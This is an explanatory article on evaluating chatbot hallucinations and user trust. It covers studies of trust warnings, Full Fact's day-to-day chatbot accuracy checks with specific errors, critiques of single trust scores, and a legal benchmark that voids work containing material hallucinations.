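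In their own experiment, 26 researchers edited text that a language model had written about scientific papers. Each researcher did one task with ordinary source citations and one with an interface that pointed out unsupported claims and omissions. The researchers trusted the model significantly less with the second interface, but they didn't change its text any more than with the first. They were working under time pressure, and some found the display cluttered. With only 26 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change in behaviour, but it shows that a drop in reported trust isn't enough to conclude that a warning works.

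These findings are mostly about warnings and explanations, so they don't show how strongly a high score leads people to accept a wrong answer. Even a little over-reliance on a weak score would be enough to do harm. Suppose users would notice 40 of 100 false answers unaided. If a score flags only 30 of them and users stop checking the rest, 70 false answers will get through instead of 60.

A company can test its own confidence display with the design used in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025). Participants answered ten yes-or-no reasoning questions, rated their confidence, and then could revise. Before revising, one group saw nothing new, a second saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of showing the confidence figure. The company should measure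 this effect separately for right and wrong answers, because if the model is usually right, a display that makes people accept every answer will improve their average accuracy even though they also accept the wrong ones.

### Answers that change from day to day

Chatbots can also give a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff labelled the replies by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, judging factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (such as balance on political questions).

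Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The errors often involved facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives several examples:

- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025 on some days, when the women's team won the European Championship, and 2022 on others.
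- On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- In some answers, Gemini and Claude gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate that £9.95 had replaced in June 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken a total of 14,526 and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but the total also included 1 August.

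A single test run would probably miss some of these errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 30% of days, one run has a 70% chance of recording a correct answer. Repeating the test may not reveal the problem if only the overall error rates are compared. A chatbot that gets three of the 22 questions wrong on Sunday and a different three wrong on Monday has an error rate of 14% both times, but it is unreliable on six questions.

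Sampling ten answers at once may not catch these changes either. If a chatbot's answer depends on the web pages it finds that day, all ten samples could repeat the same outdated figure. Errors can also last for days. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong information.

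The benchmark has 22 questions, mostly about Britain, so it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. But it is good evidence that a hallucination test should be repeated on different days, and that a published score should include the dates of those runs.

### One number, several, or a veto

Murthy and Sanneman (2025), in *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, argue that trust scores and confidence metrics address only one dimension of trust. They say we can't use these numbers to measure trustworthiness accurately or to work out how to bring users' trust into line with it, so assessment has to start from the user and go beyond what a program can compute. For example, an applicant who saw a trust score of 0.95 for the asylum payment figure still wouldn't know how old the figure was, where it came from, or whether to check it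 before making plans.

But a score can be useful for sorting answers even if it doesn't measure how much to trust each one. In the first example, a reviewer with time to check 170 answers would find 80 false ones by checking those the score flagged, compared with about 17 by checking a random selection. Sorting requires only that false answers tend to score worse than true ones. A reviewer who checked only flagged answers would never see the 20 false ones that passed, so some checks should go to a random sample of passed answers.

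But sorting answers by score doesn't justify describing the whole system with one number. A team that filters answers could report the share it passes, the share of passed answers that are false, and the share of true answers it holds back. All three are useful because a filter that blocks nearly everything will look good on the second measure but bad on the first and third. With three figures, though, buyers have to weigh them themselves, and sellers can advertise the most flattering one.

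Separate scores for each subject also keep people from applying an average risk to every subject. Suppose half of a product's questions come from a subject where 10% of answers are false and half from one where 40% are. Of all the answers that pass the threshold from the first example, 6.9% will be false. That figure overstates the risk in the easy subject (2.4%) and understates it in the hard one (12.9%). But each subject's score is based on fewer answers than an overall score. If a model fails all five tasks in a subject, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still runs from 0 to 43%.

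Another alternative is to give a piece of work no credit if it contains a serious falsehood. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* does this with 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. In a public example, a model has to review a company's contracts before a takeover and report which ones restrict a change of ownership. Three judge models grade the work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. A task's score is the share of judges that find the work meets every criterion, but any material hallucination reduces it to zero. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor errors don't affect the score.

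The Artificial Analysis launch version also required work to meet every criterion, but had no hallucination check. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added one after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. These are five of the models on the leaderboard in November 2026:

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
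| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

The scores are low partly because meeting every criterion is hard. If a task had 30 criteria and a model had an independent 94% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 30 only about 16% of the time. With 120 tasks, a score near 20% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so even the gap between the top two scores could be due to chance.

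Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but came tenth because of its hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra had hardly any hallucinations but missed more criteria, so it got almost the same score. A lawyer would need to check Muse Spark's work mainly for false statements and GPT-6 Astra's mainly for omissions. Readers can see this difference in the two columns beside the score, but not from the score alone.

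This rule closes the loophole that appeared when Meta rewarded precision alone, because a model can't score well by leaving out what the criteria require. But once the work contains one material hallucination, nine more don't lower the score any further. The result also depends heavily on how the check separates material hallucinations from minor ones. Voiding the work makes sense when one false statement could cost as much as the whole document is worth, as it might in a takeover. It is probably too harsh for a first draft that a lawyer will check line by line anyway.
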